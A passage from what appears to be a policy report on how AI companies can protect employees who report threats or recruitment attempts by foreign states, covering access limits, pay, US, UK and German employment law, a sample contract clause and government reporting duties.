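Suspension probably also carries less stigma in a nuclear unit than it would in an AI laboratory. A course of strong painkillers can take someone off duty temporarily, so colleagues can't infer much from an absence. The armed forces have plenty of other work at the same rank and salary for a technician who can't handle warheads. An AI researcher who specialises in training the largest models may find no comparable work elsewhere in the company.

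### Five ways to change access

A company has at least five options after an employee reports a threat. The entries on pay and promotion describe what it should offer under each.

| Option | Pay and equity | Promotion | What colleagues may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | As before | As before | Nothing |
| Two-person working | As before, with targets that allow for slower work | Little effect | Nothing if the whole team works this way, a lot if one person does |
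| Short pause with a fixed end date | Full salary, and shares keep vesting | Reviewers leave the pause out of the period they assess | Little if pauses are routine |
| Equivalent work elsewhere | Same grade and vesting, with any lost project bonus made up | A senior colleague in the new team agrees a route to promotion | An ordinary move, unless it happens overnight |
| Full removal | Salary and vesting guaranteed for a stated period, such as a year | Effectively stops | That the person did something wrong |

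An employee who reports an unsolicited message or an odd lunch should usually keep the same job and access. She has turned the person away and nobody has threatened anyone, so her report gives the company no reason to think her access has become more dangerous.

Two-person working means that a second employee has to approve a sensitive action before it happens. It works well against the risk that a threatened engineer will copy model weights. Thiergart and colleagues would require it for everyone who carries out critical operations on the most protected models, and would also require a second person to be present in the most secure rooms. A company that already works this way can be more generous to people who report, because it never relied on one person's honesty. But neither a second approver nor full removal can stop an engineer from describing over the phone a training method she already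 knows.

A pause gives the company time to find out what the foreign state wants and to change the engineer's permissions. It works poorly as a way to wait out the threat, because her parents may live in the same country for another 20 years. Clearance officials can count that kind of lasting exposure against a person, but a company that did so would have to continue the pause for as long as the exposure lasted.

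Details of pay can discourage employees from reporting. Suppose an engineer has $400,000 of shares vesting each year, and the company stops vesting during a 30-day pause. She loses about $33,000. In the earlier example, staying silent cost an employee who had done nothing wrong an average of $15,000, so the lost shares alone would make silence cheaper. Bonuses and later share grants often depend on performance ratings, so a manager who lowers her rating because she got less done that quarter could cost her as much.

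Colleagues will notice if pauses happen only to people who have reported something. American bank regulators have long encouraged banks to make staff in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks away each year, partly because fraud tends to surface when the person hiding it is absent. If an AI company rotated everyone with access to model weights off that work for two weeks a year, a reporter's pause would look much like anyone else's. The rotation might also make the foreign officer less likely to guess why an engineer lost access the day after a threat.

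Promises of equivalent work are hard to keep. The new job should be one that other people at the same level would willingly take. Staff from abroad may also face legal obstacles, because a visa can be tied to a particular role, and moving a foreign-person employee to work that involves export-controlled technology may require a licence. The employee has to stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending, according to Just Security, so a transfer meant to protect her could leave her with nothing to do.

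Some engineers will want to lose access so that they can truthfully tell an officer demanding files that they can no longer open them. The company should agree to such a request and give the engineer a written right to return, so that she doesn't have to choose between her parents' safety and her career. It should not assume that every engineer would want this, because an officer who hears that an engineer has lost access may get angry instead of giving up.

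### Checking the reporter again

After a report, the security team may want to look further into the employee's finances, travel and contacts. If a company in California hires outside investigators for this, the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act may apply. According to Just Security, when an outside firm prepares an "investigative consumer report" for employment purposes, the employer must tell the employee in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer the right to request a copy.

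Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He argued that a company should not have to share a counterintelligence assessment with a job candidate. His objection also has some force for employees who report threats. If an engineer reports a threat from an officer, the company's assessment of that officer might mention a colleague who also reported the officer, or explain how the company identified the officer.

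The law relaxes its requirements for notice and permission when the employer suspects the person of wrongdoing. A company that used this exception for someone who had reported a threat would be recording her as a suspect after promising to treat her as a target. If the company does suspect her of something, the committee should hear the evidence. Otherwise the company should ask for her permission, tell her what the investigators will look at and say beforehand what will happen if she refuses. A refusal might justify limiting her most sensitive access, but she shouldn't lose her job over it.

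The company's own security staff can do much of the work by checking access logs and interviewing her, without commissioning an outside report. Other employment and privacy laws would still apply. Investigators should not contact her relatives, their neighbours or their employers abroad without her agreement, because the foreign service could learn from a single phone call that she has talked.

Just Security suggests the government could withhold the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access, and that Congress could override the California procedures for a small set of sensitive AI jobs. Either change would make checks easier, but an employee can't answer a recommendation that comes without reasons. The aerospace executive whom a rival accused in 2020 kept his clearance because he could see the allegation and refute it. At a minimum, the company should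 tell an employee which of her contacts or actions caused the concern, even if it can't tell her how anyone found out.

### The same rules for executives

Staff will judge a promise partly by how the company treats its most senior people. Suppose a chief executive tells the board that a close friend may have ties to a foreign intelligence service. The board looks into it, decides within two weeks that the friendship poses no security risk, and leaves the executive's job and access unchanged.

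An engineer still waiting for a decision months after reporting a similar friendship would notice how quickly the executive got an answer, even if the decision is right and the board has good reasons for keeping the details private. The defence consultant who reported his Russian acquaintances the next day waited two years and nine months to learn that he could keep his clearance.

The right limits depend on what each person can reach, so they may differ even when reporters are treated equally. A chief executive knows the company's plans and customers but seldom needs permission to copy model weights, so the company could withdraw it without affecting the job. The procedure can be the same for everyone, with the same deadlines, standard of evidence and protection of pay during a pause. If an engineer has to stay away while the company makes inquiries, so should a vice-president. For the most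 senior staff, the committee's outside member should make the decision, because everyone else on it may owe their job to the person they are judging.

### A rule for one threatened engineer

The company can decide each case in four steps:

1. List what the employee can do alone that the company could not undo, starting with whatever the foreign state has asked for.
2. Put those actions under two-person approval the same day. If that isn't possible, pause them for no more than 30 days.
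3. Leave the rest of the employee's access alone, and keep pay, vesting and review dates as they were.
4. On the end date, restore everything unless the committee gives specific written reasons for a further limit with a new end date. If the threat continues and two-person approval cannot control the risk, offer equivalent work with a right to return. Use full removal only if the employee asks for it, or if the committee finds that the employee gave away something serious or lied about it.

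Suppose an engineer works on training methods. A foreign state's security officers visit her parents and tell them she should send internal notes on the next training run by the end of the month. She reports the demand the following morning and has sent nothing. She can read the notes of three projects, export files to her laptop and start training jobs. Copying model weights already takes two people.

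Restricting note exports matters most, because the company could never get exported notes back. The security team requires a second person's approval for any export from the reporter's account and removes her access to the two projects she doesn't work on. She stays on her own project, since taking her off it would not remove what she already knows. She could still photograph her screen, so the team logs which notes she opens and tells her about the logging. Her manager learns only that her permissions have changed.

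On day 25 an officer calls her and repeats the demand, and she reports that too. The threat hasn't ended, but she has now resisted it twice and told the company both times. The committee extends the limit on exports for another 90 days, because the limit inconveniences her little and blocks what the officer wants. The committee also gives her back one of the closed projects, which she now needs for her work.

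The answer would be different if she were one of the few people who approve the movement of model weights. Each move needs two approvers, so a foreign service that could pressure her would need only one more recruit. The company should pause her approval role on the first day. If the officers can still reach her parents after 30 days, it should offer her other work at the same grade, with the same shares and a right to return. She would still lose a large part of her job, and the company should state this in its written policy before anyone in that role has to decide whether to report.

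## How a private employer can bind itself

A company can specify in a written policy what will happen to a threatened engineer's job, pay and access, but it can still dismiss her if the policy isn't legally binding. Whether it is binding depends mostly on state contract law. At-will employment is only a default, so an employer and an employee can agree that the employer needs a reason to dismiss. When this is litigated, the dispute is usually over whether they did agree.

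### When a policy becomes a contract

Richard Woolley joined the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche in New Jersey in 1969 without a written contract. About a month later he received a personnel manual, which he understood as a promise that the company would dismiss people only for cause and only after certain steps. In April 1978 he gave his supervisors a report on piping problems in one of the company's buildings. In May they asked him to resign, saying that a general manager had lost confidence in him, and in July they dismissed him. The New Jersey Supreme Court held in *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche, Inc.* (1985) that a promise of job security in a manual can bind the employer unless the manual carries a clear and prominent disclaimer.

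The judges noted that Hoffmann-La Roche had almost invariably followed its manual while denying that it had to. Similarly, if an AI company had a good record but no legal obligation, its staff could not tell whether it would still behave well when doing so was against its interests.

Under the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, an effective disclaimer must state plainly that the employer can dismiss anyone at any time, with or without cause. Such a disclaimer could cancel a no-fault rule elsewhere in the same handbook.

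California law, which governs where most of the leading AI companies are based, is somewhat more favorable to employees on this point. John Guz had worked for the engineering company Bechtel for 22 years when it closed his unit and laid him off. Although a company policy stated that staff had no guarantee of continued employment, the California Supreme Court ruled in *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc* (2000) that a jury could still find Bechtel bound by the specific procedures in its written policies, such as warning poor performers before dismissing them. But Guz could enforce only those procedures. His long service, raises and good reviews did not create a right to keep his job, and the duty of good faith implied in every contract could not create one either.

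A company that wants to be bound should write a specific rule. A court might enforce "we will not dismiss an employee for making a report", but it would find almost nothing to enforce in "we support employees who come forward".

An offer letter may override even a specific rule. Brook Dore signed a letter from the advertising agency Arnold Worldwide that described his job as at will and let the company end it "at any time". He argued that the phrase covered only timing, not whether the company needed a reason. The California Supreme Court disagreed in *Dore v. Arnold Worldwide*, holding that the signed letter defeated any implied promise. US technology companies commonly use such letters, so a no-fault rule that exists only on the company intranet probably wouldn't override them. The company has to amend the letter in a document that both sides sign.

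A promise about access to restricted models can also be enforceable. In the California Supreme Court's *Scott v. Pacific Gas & Electric Co* (1995), demoted employees won a contract claim because their employer had promised not to demote them without good cause. Losing access is similar to a demotion, and a company could make a comparable promise about it.

### How Pacific Bell withdrew a promise

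In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell promised its managers that if it eliminated their jobs, it would retrain and reassign them. It said it would keep this policy "so long as there is no change that will materially affect" its business plan. The company told managers that this condition referred to a serious financial situation and was not an "easy out".

In January 1990 Pacific Bell's chief executive warned managers that the policy might end. In October 1991 the company announced that it would end the policy on 1 April 1992 to gain flexibility and compete better. Managers who stayed would get improved pensions, and those who left could take severance pay. Sixty former managers later sued, but 52 of them had signed away their claims.

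A federal judge ruled for the other eight because Pacific Bell had not shown that the change in its business had occurred. The company chose not to argue that it had. The federal appeals court then asked California's highest court whether an employer could end such a policy before the policy's own condition was met.

By four votes to three, the California Supreme Court answered yes in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000). An employer may end a job-security policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time, on reasonable notice and without interfering with vested benefits, meaning benefits that employees have already earned, such as a pension. The majority gave these reasons:

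- The managers accepted the new terms by continuing to work, and their continued employment was enough in return.
- The promise had not been empty, because Pacific Bell had to honour it while it was in force.
- Job security is not a vested benefit. No court had treated it as one for private-sector employees.
- The condition did not give the policy a fixed duration, because nobody could reasonably measure when such a change had happened.

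Chief Justice George objected in dissent that Pacific Bell had never called the condition unmeasurable. Under the majority's rule, he wrote, a promise would be "only as good as the employer's desire to keep the promise". He also pointed out that companies offer job security when workers are scarce, and employees need it when business turns bad. In the federal appeal, *Asmus v. Pacific Bell*, the Ninth Circuit then applied the majority's answer in the company's favour.

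Arizona's highest court had reached the opposite result a year earlier. It held that once a handbook policy becomes part of the contract, an employer needs the employee's actual agreement to change it, and that continuing to work does not count as agreement. Otherwise the employer could change the terms and dismiss the employee on the same day.

*Asmus* is a serious problem for a no-fault rule in California. Suppose an engineer reports two paid articles in March and the company withdraws its amnesty in December. The engineer cannot take the report back, but if protection from dismissal is not a vested benefit, the company might argue that the engineer is now an ordinary at-will employee. The decision also leaves "reasonable" vague. Pacific Bell had kept its policy for about six years and gave more than five months' notice, so a company that withdrew a promise after one year with 30 days'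 notice could not be sure of winning.

A company can avoid most of this through careful drafting. It can promise protection for a fixed period, such as two years from the report, because *Asmus* concerned promises of indefinite duration. It can also turn the dated receipt it gives each reporting employee into a signed agreement, in which the employee supplies the information in exchange for the terms in force that day. A later change of policy would then not change that agreement.

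### Reliance and fraud

An employee without an enforceable contract may still have a claim if they relied on the employer's promise. According to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's guide for employers, *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition*, a California company that lures someone from another job with promises it does not keep can owe that person the lost income, even if the old job was at will. An engineer who confessed because her company promised amnesty and then lost her job could make a similar argument, since her confession gave the company the facts it used against her.

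To prove fraud, the employee also has to show that the company never meant to keep its word. Andrew Lazar was running his family's restaurant-equipment business in New York when Rykoff-Sexton recruited him to Los Angeles. He alleged that the company promised him a secure job and refused him a written contract because "our word is our bond", while it was already planning a merger that would eliminate his post. It dismissed him about two years after he started. In *Lazar v. Superior Court (Rykoff-Sexton, Inc.)* (1996), the California Supreme Court allowed him to sue for fraud on those allegations.

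The judges distinguished an earlier case in which a welder named Hunter resigned after a supervisor falsely told him that the company had eliminated his job. Hunter had a good claim for breach of contract but not for fraud, because the employer could have dismissed him without lying. Lazar's case was different because his employer could not have made him leave New York.

A company that offers an amnesty to identify people and dismiss them would be closer to Lazar's employer, since it could not otherwise make them confess. A company that sincerely makes the promise and later regrets it has not committed fraud. If Hunter's case is the guide, a company that later invents a reorganisation to get rid of an employee who reported has not committed fraud either.

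An at-will letter also weakens an employee's fraud claim. Dore's fraud claim failed because he had signed such a letter and so could not show that he was justified in relying on anything else he had been told, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Dore v. Arnold Worldwide, Inc* (2006).

### Does whistleblower law cover a foreign approach?

Daniel Foley managed the Los Angeles branch of Interactive Data, a computer-services company. In January 1983 he told a vice-president that the FBI was investigating his new boss for embezzling from a previous employer. By his account, the vice-president told him to forget what he had heard. Two months later the company forced him out, two days after paying him a merit bonus.

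Courts sometimes award damages to employees dismissed for a reason that offends public policy, such as refusing to commit a crime. In *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp* (1988), the California Supreme Court rejected such a claim because Foley's warning served only his employer's private interest, but it allowed his claim that the company had broken an implied promise of job security to go ahead.

An engineer who reports a foreign recruiter has a better argument than Foley had, since the public has an interest in keeping advanced AI from hostile states. But the judges in *Foley* were more willing to protect people who report crimes to the authorities. An engineer who also tells the FBI may therefore be safer than one who tells only the company, an incentive that a security team would not want to create.

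California has since strengthened its whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes it as the most important existing protection for staff at leading AI companies. The statute now covers reports made inside the company, and its text does not require the employer to be the one breaking the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information reveals a violation of a law or regulation.

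That requirement gives the least protection to the early reports a company most wants. If a stranger offers an engineer $50,000 for unpublished training methods, she can cite attempted theft of trade secrets, and a threat against her parents may amount to extortion. But a suspicious lunch invitation or a request for an article on public AI policy breaks no law.

The statute covers disclosures to the government, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. A security officer would normally qualify, but an outside ombudsperson with no power to investigate might not, so the company should promise the same protection for disclosures to either.

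Employees who have partly complied with a foreign state's demands are the hardest to cover. The statute forbids punishing an employee for disclosing a violation, but it does not protect employees from punishment for their own part in it. It also does not apply to action against staff who breach trade-secret confidentiality. An engineer who admits having sent training notes to a foreign officer could lose her job for sending them, and the company could accurately say that it had not punished her for reporting it.

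California's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) added a presumption of retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of protected conduct. The presumption is in section 98.6, which covers conduct under section 1102.5 by cross-reference. If an engineer made a protected report on 1 March, the presumption would apply to any punishment until the end of May. The company could still rebut it with a good reason, or avoid it by delaying the punishment until June. An employee who wins can get the job back, lost wages and a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, though the penalty is small compared with the pay at stake.

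SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, gives little protection to employees who report an approach by a foreign state. Its main protection covers employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks. They may report that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A foreign recruiter's message to an engineer is not a company activity, and most engineers don't hold the jobs this protection covers.

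The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would come closer. It would protect reports of security failures that could let outsiders, including foreign ones, acquire advanced AI technology. It would probably cover a report that someone had already handed over files, but it might not cover a report of an approach that the engineer refused, because there would have been no security failure. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

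### Treating reporters differently by nationality

Suppose two engineers, one born in Shanghai and one in Leeds, report the same kind of threat, and the company suspends only the first one's access. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars most employers from discriminating by national origin in dismissal, pay and other conditions of work, and it protects foreign citizens working in the United States. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an employee who challenges a transfer has to show only some harm, not serious harm. Taking an engineer off an important project could be enough harm even if she kept her salary.

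The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids discrimination by citizenship in hiring and firing, but it protects only US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. An engineer on a temporary work visa has to rely on another law, such as a Reconstruction-era civil rights law that some federal courts have applied to citizenship discrimination.

Both laws have exceptions for national security, but a company cannot create one for itself. Title VII lets an employer exclude someone who fails a security requirement that the government imposes on the job or the premises under a statute or executive order. The immigration law permits citizenship rules that a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires. A company's belief that Chinese staff are riskier meets neither condition.

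Export controls give companies more room to restrict an employee's work, because a company without the necessary licence has to keep foreign-person employees away from controlled work, whether or not anyone has made a report. It may not restrict a US citizen on the grounds that she was born in the same country as those employees. Some companies have made mistakes in this area by being too cautious. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department concluded that the company's export checks had led it to demand unnecessary documents from permanent residents.

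A company can still act on a real danger, such as a visit by foreign officials to an engineer's parents, but it should respond the same way whether the parents live in Tehran, Moscow or Paris. Even a neutral question such as "Can a foreign state reach your family?" will affect some nationalities more than others, so the company should be able to explain why the particular job requires asking it. The committee that reviews access can reduce the risk of discrimination by recording what the foreign state did and what the employee can access, and by leaving out birthplace unless a legal rule makes it relevant.

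### What an AI engineer stands to lose

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, cites self-reported data that put median total pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year. Roughly $245,000 to $317,000 of that (44–57%) is equity, meaning shares or similar rights. People who report their pay online may not be typical, but a promise that protected only salary would leave out about half of what many engineers earn.

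Most equity vests over several years, and an employee who leaves normally loses whatever has not vested. An engineer whose four-year grant vests $400,000 of shares each year loses $1.2 million if dismissed after the first year. The California Supreme Court suggested in *Guz* that dismissing someone merely to avoid paying compensation already earned might be unlawful. Unvested shares are harder to claim on that basis because the employee has not yet earned them.

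A foreign employee's visa may also depend on the job. Holders of the common H-1B work visa who lose their jobs usually have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave, so Ganz and Koch overstate the risk when they write that workers without citizenship who lose their jobs for whistleblowing will have their visas revoked. But a retaliation claim can take years, and an engineer who has to leave the country will find it hard to pursue one. Severance pay helps with this only if the company also keeps the person employed, on leave if necessary, while they look for a new sponsor.

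Many US employers also require staff to take disputes to private arbitration. Arbitration can be quicker than court, but colleagues rarely learn the result, and courts seldom correct an arbitrator's mistakes.

### Two episodes at OpenAI

In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or give up their vested equity. As LawAI explains, the terms would have barred them for life from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. OpenAI quickly apologised and promised to remove the terms from future contracts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

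Reputational pressure worked in this case, but only after former employees went public. A dispute over a foreign approach is much less likely to become public, because the employee may be embarrassed or fear for relatives, and the company can cite security. The episode also gave AI staff a reason to read the terms of their agreements closely, since a company's power to take away someone's shares can keep that person quiet even if the company never uses it.

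OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its safety staff, the month before. By his account, he had received a formal warning for sending board members a memo that said the company's security was too weak to stop foreign states from stealing its secrets. He said the company dismissed him for sharing an internal document with outside researchers, though he had removed anything sensitive from it, and told him the memo was a major reason. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure, and disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

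Aschenbrenner was criticising the company's defences, not reporting that a foreign state had approached him. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and an employer can have more than one motive. But an engineer at any AI company who is considering going to security will have heard of someone who raised the subject of foreign espionage and then lost his job. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, the company is worse off for having no independent finding to show its staff.

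### Comparing commitment devices

| Device | What the employee gains | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| For-cause clause | The company needs a reason to dismiss | Find a minor breach of some other rule |
| Fixed severance with accelerated vesting | Dismissal has a known price | Make the job unbearable until the employee resigns |
| Burden of proof on the employer | No need to prove what managers were thinking | Build up a file of poor reviews |
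| Outside arbiter | Someone independent sees the evidence | Choose a friendly arbiter or hold back documents |
| Advance notice of changes | Time to report on the old terms | Apply the new terms to old reports |
| Published outcomes | Evidence of how the company treated others | Label dismissals as unrelated |

A for-cause clause may not protect an employee whom the company honestly but wrongly suspects of helping a foreign state. California judges generally ask whether the employer acted honestly and after an appropriate investigation, and need not decide whether the employee did what the company believed. Seyfarth Shaw cites a case in which the employer won although its investigation "was not perfect". The clause should therefore list the permitted reasons for dismissal and require the company to prove that the conduct took place.

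Severance is easier to enforce because nobody has to argue about why the company dismissed the employee. Suppose an employee who is dismissed after reporting receives a year's salary of $250,000 and a year's shares worth $400,000. In the earlier example, where losing the job costs $1.5 million and concealment has a 10% chance of detection, the employee would be better off reporting as long as the chance of dismissal was below about 29%, up from 17% without severance. Breaking its promise would also cost the company $650,000. A very rich company might pay that and dismiss the employee anyway, but the employee would at least have the money.

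The burden of proof matters most when the facts are unclear. In California whistleblower cases, once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. Ganz and Koch recommend this standard for AI laws generally. A company can adopt it by contract for reports that no whistleblower law covers, and can go further by not requiring the employee to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The main added work for an honest company is keeping good records.

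An outside arbiter is useful only if the company cannot choose the arbiter alone or withhold documents. The employee and the company could pick from a list that elected staff representatives have approved. The employee should remain free to go to court instead.

Notice prevents the sudden withdrawal that worried the Arizona judges, and published totals let staff compare the promise with what happened. But neither does much for an employee on the day they are dismissed. Of the six devices, automatic severance and the burden of proof probably help a frightened employee most, because they work even if the company has turned hostile.

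### A sample clause

The company and each employee would sign the following terms at hiring or when the policy begins. A lawyer would need to adapt the terms to state law and the company's share plan.

> 1. This clause overrides any at-will term between the company and the employee.
> 2. The company will not dismiss or demote the employee, cut pay or withhold shares because the employee self-reported, was targeted by a foreign state, or engaged in conduct that the amnesty policy forgives.
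> 3. If the company dismisses the employee within 24 months of a self-report, it will pay 12 months' salary and vest the shares due in the next 12 months. It owes neither if it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it acted only because of (a) serious misconduct that the policy does not forgive, or (b) a layoff that would have included the employee without the report.
> 4. A resignation counts as a dismissal if the company has cut the employee's pay or grade, or taken away most of their work, without offering equivalent work.
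> 5. The employee may take a dispute to the agreed outside arbiter or to court. The company pays the arbiter.
> 6. The company may change this clause on 90 days' notice. The terms in force on the day of a self-report continue to govern that report.
> 7. The company will not transfer its business, or most of its staff or technology, unless the recipient accepts this clause in writing. If the company makes the transfer without that acceptance, the payment in paragraph 3 falls due.
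> 8. This clause does not limit any legal duty or the employee's right to speak to the government.

The last paragraph is necessary because a government order about access can override anything the company has promised.

### A disguised dismissal

Suppose an engineer reports a threat in March and the company dismisses her in September for slow work. The 90-day presumption has expired, so under an ordinary at-will letter she would have to prove retaliation with whatever emails she could get. The sample clause still lets the company dismiss her, but slow work is not one of its two exceptions, so the company owes her $650,000 on the figures above. She doesn't have to show that her manager was lying.

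Sometimes the manager will be telling the truth, and a poor performer will receive a generous payment. A company that finds this unacceptable could add an exception for written warnings that predate the report. It should not accept later warnings, because a hostile manager could easily produce them.

A company might instead search her laptop for misconduct. Paragraph 3 requires the misconduct to be serious and the only reason for acting against her, which would rule out a file she once saved in the wrong folder. The clause doesn't stop the company from waiting until month 25 to act. Paragraph 2 would still protect her then, but she would have to prove the company's motive herself. A longer period would protect her better but place a greater burden on the company.

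### A layoff

*Guz* shows why a policy needs separate wording on layoffs. Bechtel's policy promised poor performers warnings before dismissal, and its president was unhappy with the performance of Guz's unit. The court held that Bechtel could still close the whole unit, because no policy restricted reorganisations. In the same way, an AI company could close a six-person team that included an employee who had reported an approach.

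Under the sample clause, the company has to prove that it would have laid her off even if she had not reported. It could do this with a dated list drawn up before she came forward, or by showing that the people who chose which teams to cut did not know about the report. Keeping her name from managers therefore protects the company as well as her. If someone added her team to the list a week after she reported, the company would probably have to pay.

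The same exception limits abuse. An engineer who hears rumours of job cuts might report an old LinkedIn message in the hope of becoming too expensive to lay off. If the company was going to cut the job anyway, the engineer still gets only the ordinary severance.

### A change of ownership

If a buyer acquires the company's shares, the employer is usually still the same legal entity and the clause continues. If the buyer acquires only the assets, it can generally choose which contracts to take over, and could offer the engineer a new at-will letter. Paragraph 7 requires the seller to make the buyer accept the clause first.

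AI companies also change hands without a formal sale. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and licensed its technology without buying the company. A clause that mentioned only a "sale" would not have covered that deal, so the sample clause refers to staff and technology.

A seller that has run out of money still cannot pay, so a small company might need insurance or a reserve that its creditors cannot reach. A buyer's lawyers will also want to know about every liability, but a list of people entitled to payment would reveal whom foreign services have approached. The company should disclose only the number of agreements and their total cost, and let the outside arbiter hold the names until the new owner has accepted the terms.

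### Where dismissal needs a reason

An engineer in London or Munich starts with more protection. In Britain, an employee can challenge an unfair dismissal after two years' service, a period that falls to six months in January 2027. The employer must show a recognised reason, such as conduct or redundancy, and must have acted reasonably. But the recognised reasons include "some other substantial reason", which might cover a security risk, and a tribunal must reject the claim if the employer acted to safeguard national security.

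In Germany, employees with more than six months' service at all but the smallest workplaces can be dismissed only for reasons connected with their person, their conduct or urgent business needs. An employer with a works council must consult it first. German courts allow dismissal on strong suspicion of serious misconduct if the employer has tried to establish the facts and heard the employee. In both countries, employment contracts also generally pass to the buyer when a business is sold.

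A company in either country can therefore leave out much of the sample clause, including the words that override at-will employment. It still needs to promise not to treat a report as grounds for suspicion, and to protect the employee's access and unvested shares, which dismissal law covers poorly. A company with offices in San Francisco and London should also give both offices the same terms. Otherwise, its American engineers will notice that London colleagues doing the same work can report a recruiter at less risk.

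## What the company will tell the government

The sample clause leaves every legal duty in place, so an engineer considering a report also needs to know when the company will pass it to the government. The law sometimes requires the company to notify an agency, and sometimes requires it to answer only if an agency asks. In other cases the company can choose. An AI company with no classified contracts can usually choose whether to report an approach or a threat, and it should tell staff in advance how it will decide.

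### When the company must notify someone

Companies with a facility clearance, which they need for classified work, have the broadest duty to report. Under eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*, they must promptly write to the nearest FBI field office about "actual, probable, or possible espionage" at any of their locations, and send a copy to the agency that oversees their clearance. They must also report suspicious contacts with cleared employees, including any that suggest a foreign intelligence service may be targeting the employee. DCSA (2021), the Pentagon agency that oversees most cleared contractors, gives the example of a personal contact who asks about someone's co-workers or job duties.

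The company must therefore report an approach to a cleared engineer even if it involves no threat or demand. Its duty is less clear for an uncleared colleague, because the suspicious-contact rule mainly covers cleared staff. The espionage rule has no such limit, but it applies only to "possible espionage". A friendly stranger at a gym may not meet that standard, but a demand for training notes backed by a threat very probably does.

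The same regulation restricts what a cleared contractor can forgive. The contractor must report adverse information about cleared employees, even after they leave, though it may not pass on rumour. It must apply a graduated scale of discipline to security violations, and its final report to the government must describe any action it took and whether the employee acted deliberately. Counselling could be the lowest step on that scale, but the company cannot promise a cleared engineer that a violation will go unreported.

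State AI laws cover little of this problem. *California SB 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York's RAISE Act will apply the same test from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Developers there will have 72 hours to report to a new office within the state's financial regulator, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

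An engineer could thus give a foreign state a complete copy of a model without either law requiring a report, unless an injury or another listed harm followed. A threat to kill the engineer's father would not require a report either, because the model played no part in the threat.

European rules are stricter about theft. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, Kodama and Chen (2026) explain that companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the removal of model weights, within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. A Californian company may therefore have to report a theft to the EU even if California does not require a report.

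Export law has two regimes. One, the State Department's rules for defence exports, requires anyone who knows of a proposed or actual transfer of controlled defence data to a listed country, such as China or Russia, to inform the department immediately. A recruiter's request for such data might trigger that duty. Few AI engineers handle defence data directly, but Just Security points out that a company cannot always tell in advance whether a model's output will count as defence data.

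Disclosing violations of the Commerce Department's rules on technology with both civilian and military uses is voluntary. But the department's penalty guidelines, as revised in 2024, treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. A company faces this choice only after someone has released controlled technology, so if an employee refuses an approach, the company has no violation to disclose.

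| Rule | Bare approach | Threat | Partial compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared contractor's reports | Yes for cleared staff, perhaps for others | Yes for cleared staff, very probably for others | Almost always |
| SB 53 and RAISE | No | No | Only if injury or another listed harm followed |
| EU Code of Practice | No | No | Yes, if model weights left the company |
| Defence-export rules | Only if the request was for controlled defence data | Only if the demand was for controlled defence data | Yes, if such data went to a listed country |
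| Commerce export rules | No | No | Voluntary, but silence can increase a penalty |

A company can also create duties for itself. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and fines them up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. If a company commits in its framework to telling the government about every attempted theft, it can no longer promise staff that it will ask them before doing so.

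### When the government asks

A grand jury can subpoena a company's records about an approach, a threat or a payment, even if the company had no duty to volunteer them. A private promise of confidentiality does not excuse the company from complying, and a company, unlike a person, has no right to refuse because the records incriminate it. It can ask a judge to narrow the subpoena and can withhold communications protected by lawyer-client privilege.

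The company may usually tell the employee about a grand jury subpoena, because federal secrecy rules do not generally bind the recipient. Some other demands come with a secrecy order. For example, the FBI can issue a national security letter without a judge's approval, and it usually forbids the recipient to reveal the letter. These letters cover limited records, mainly from communications and financial firms, so the FBI would not normally use one to get a personnel file. But a company that runs a chat service might receive one about a user who is also an employee. The company can therefore honestly promise only to tell the employee about a demand when the law allows.

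Keeping fewer records reduces what a subpoena can reach. The receiving body could delete interview notes on a fixed schedule once the committee has decided a case, unless another rule requires it to keep them. But it has to stop deleting them as soon as the company expects an investigation, because destroying records to impede one is a serious crime.

### Why silence is seldom a crime

Misprision of felony is a federal offence that carries up to three years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that someone committed a felony, and that the defendant knew about it, failed to tell the authorities and took some active step to conceal it. Managers sometimes mistakenly assume that this offence requires them to report any crime they hear about.

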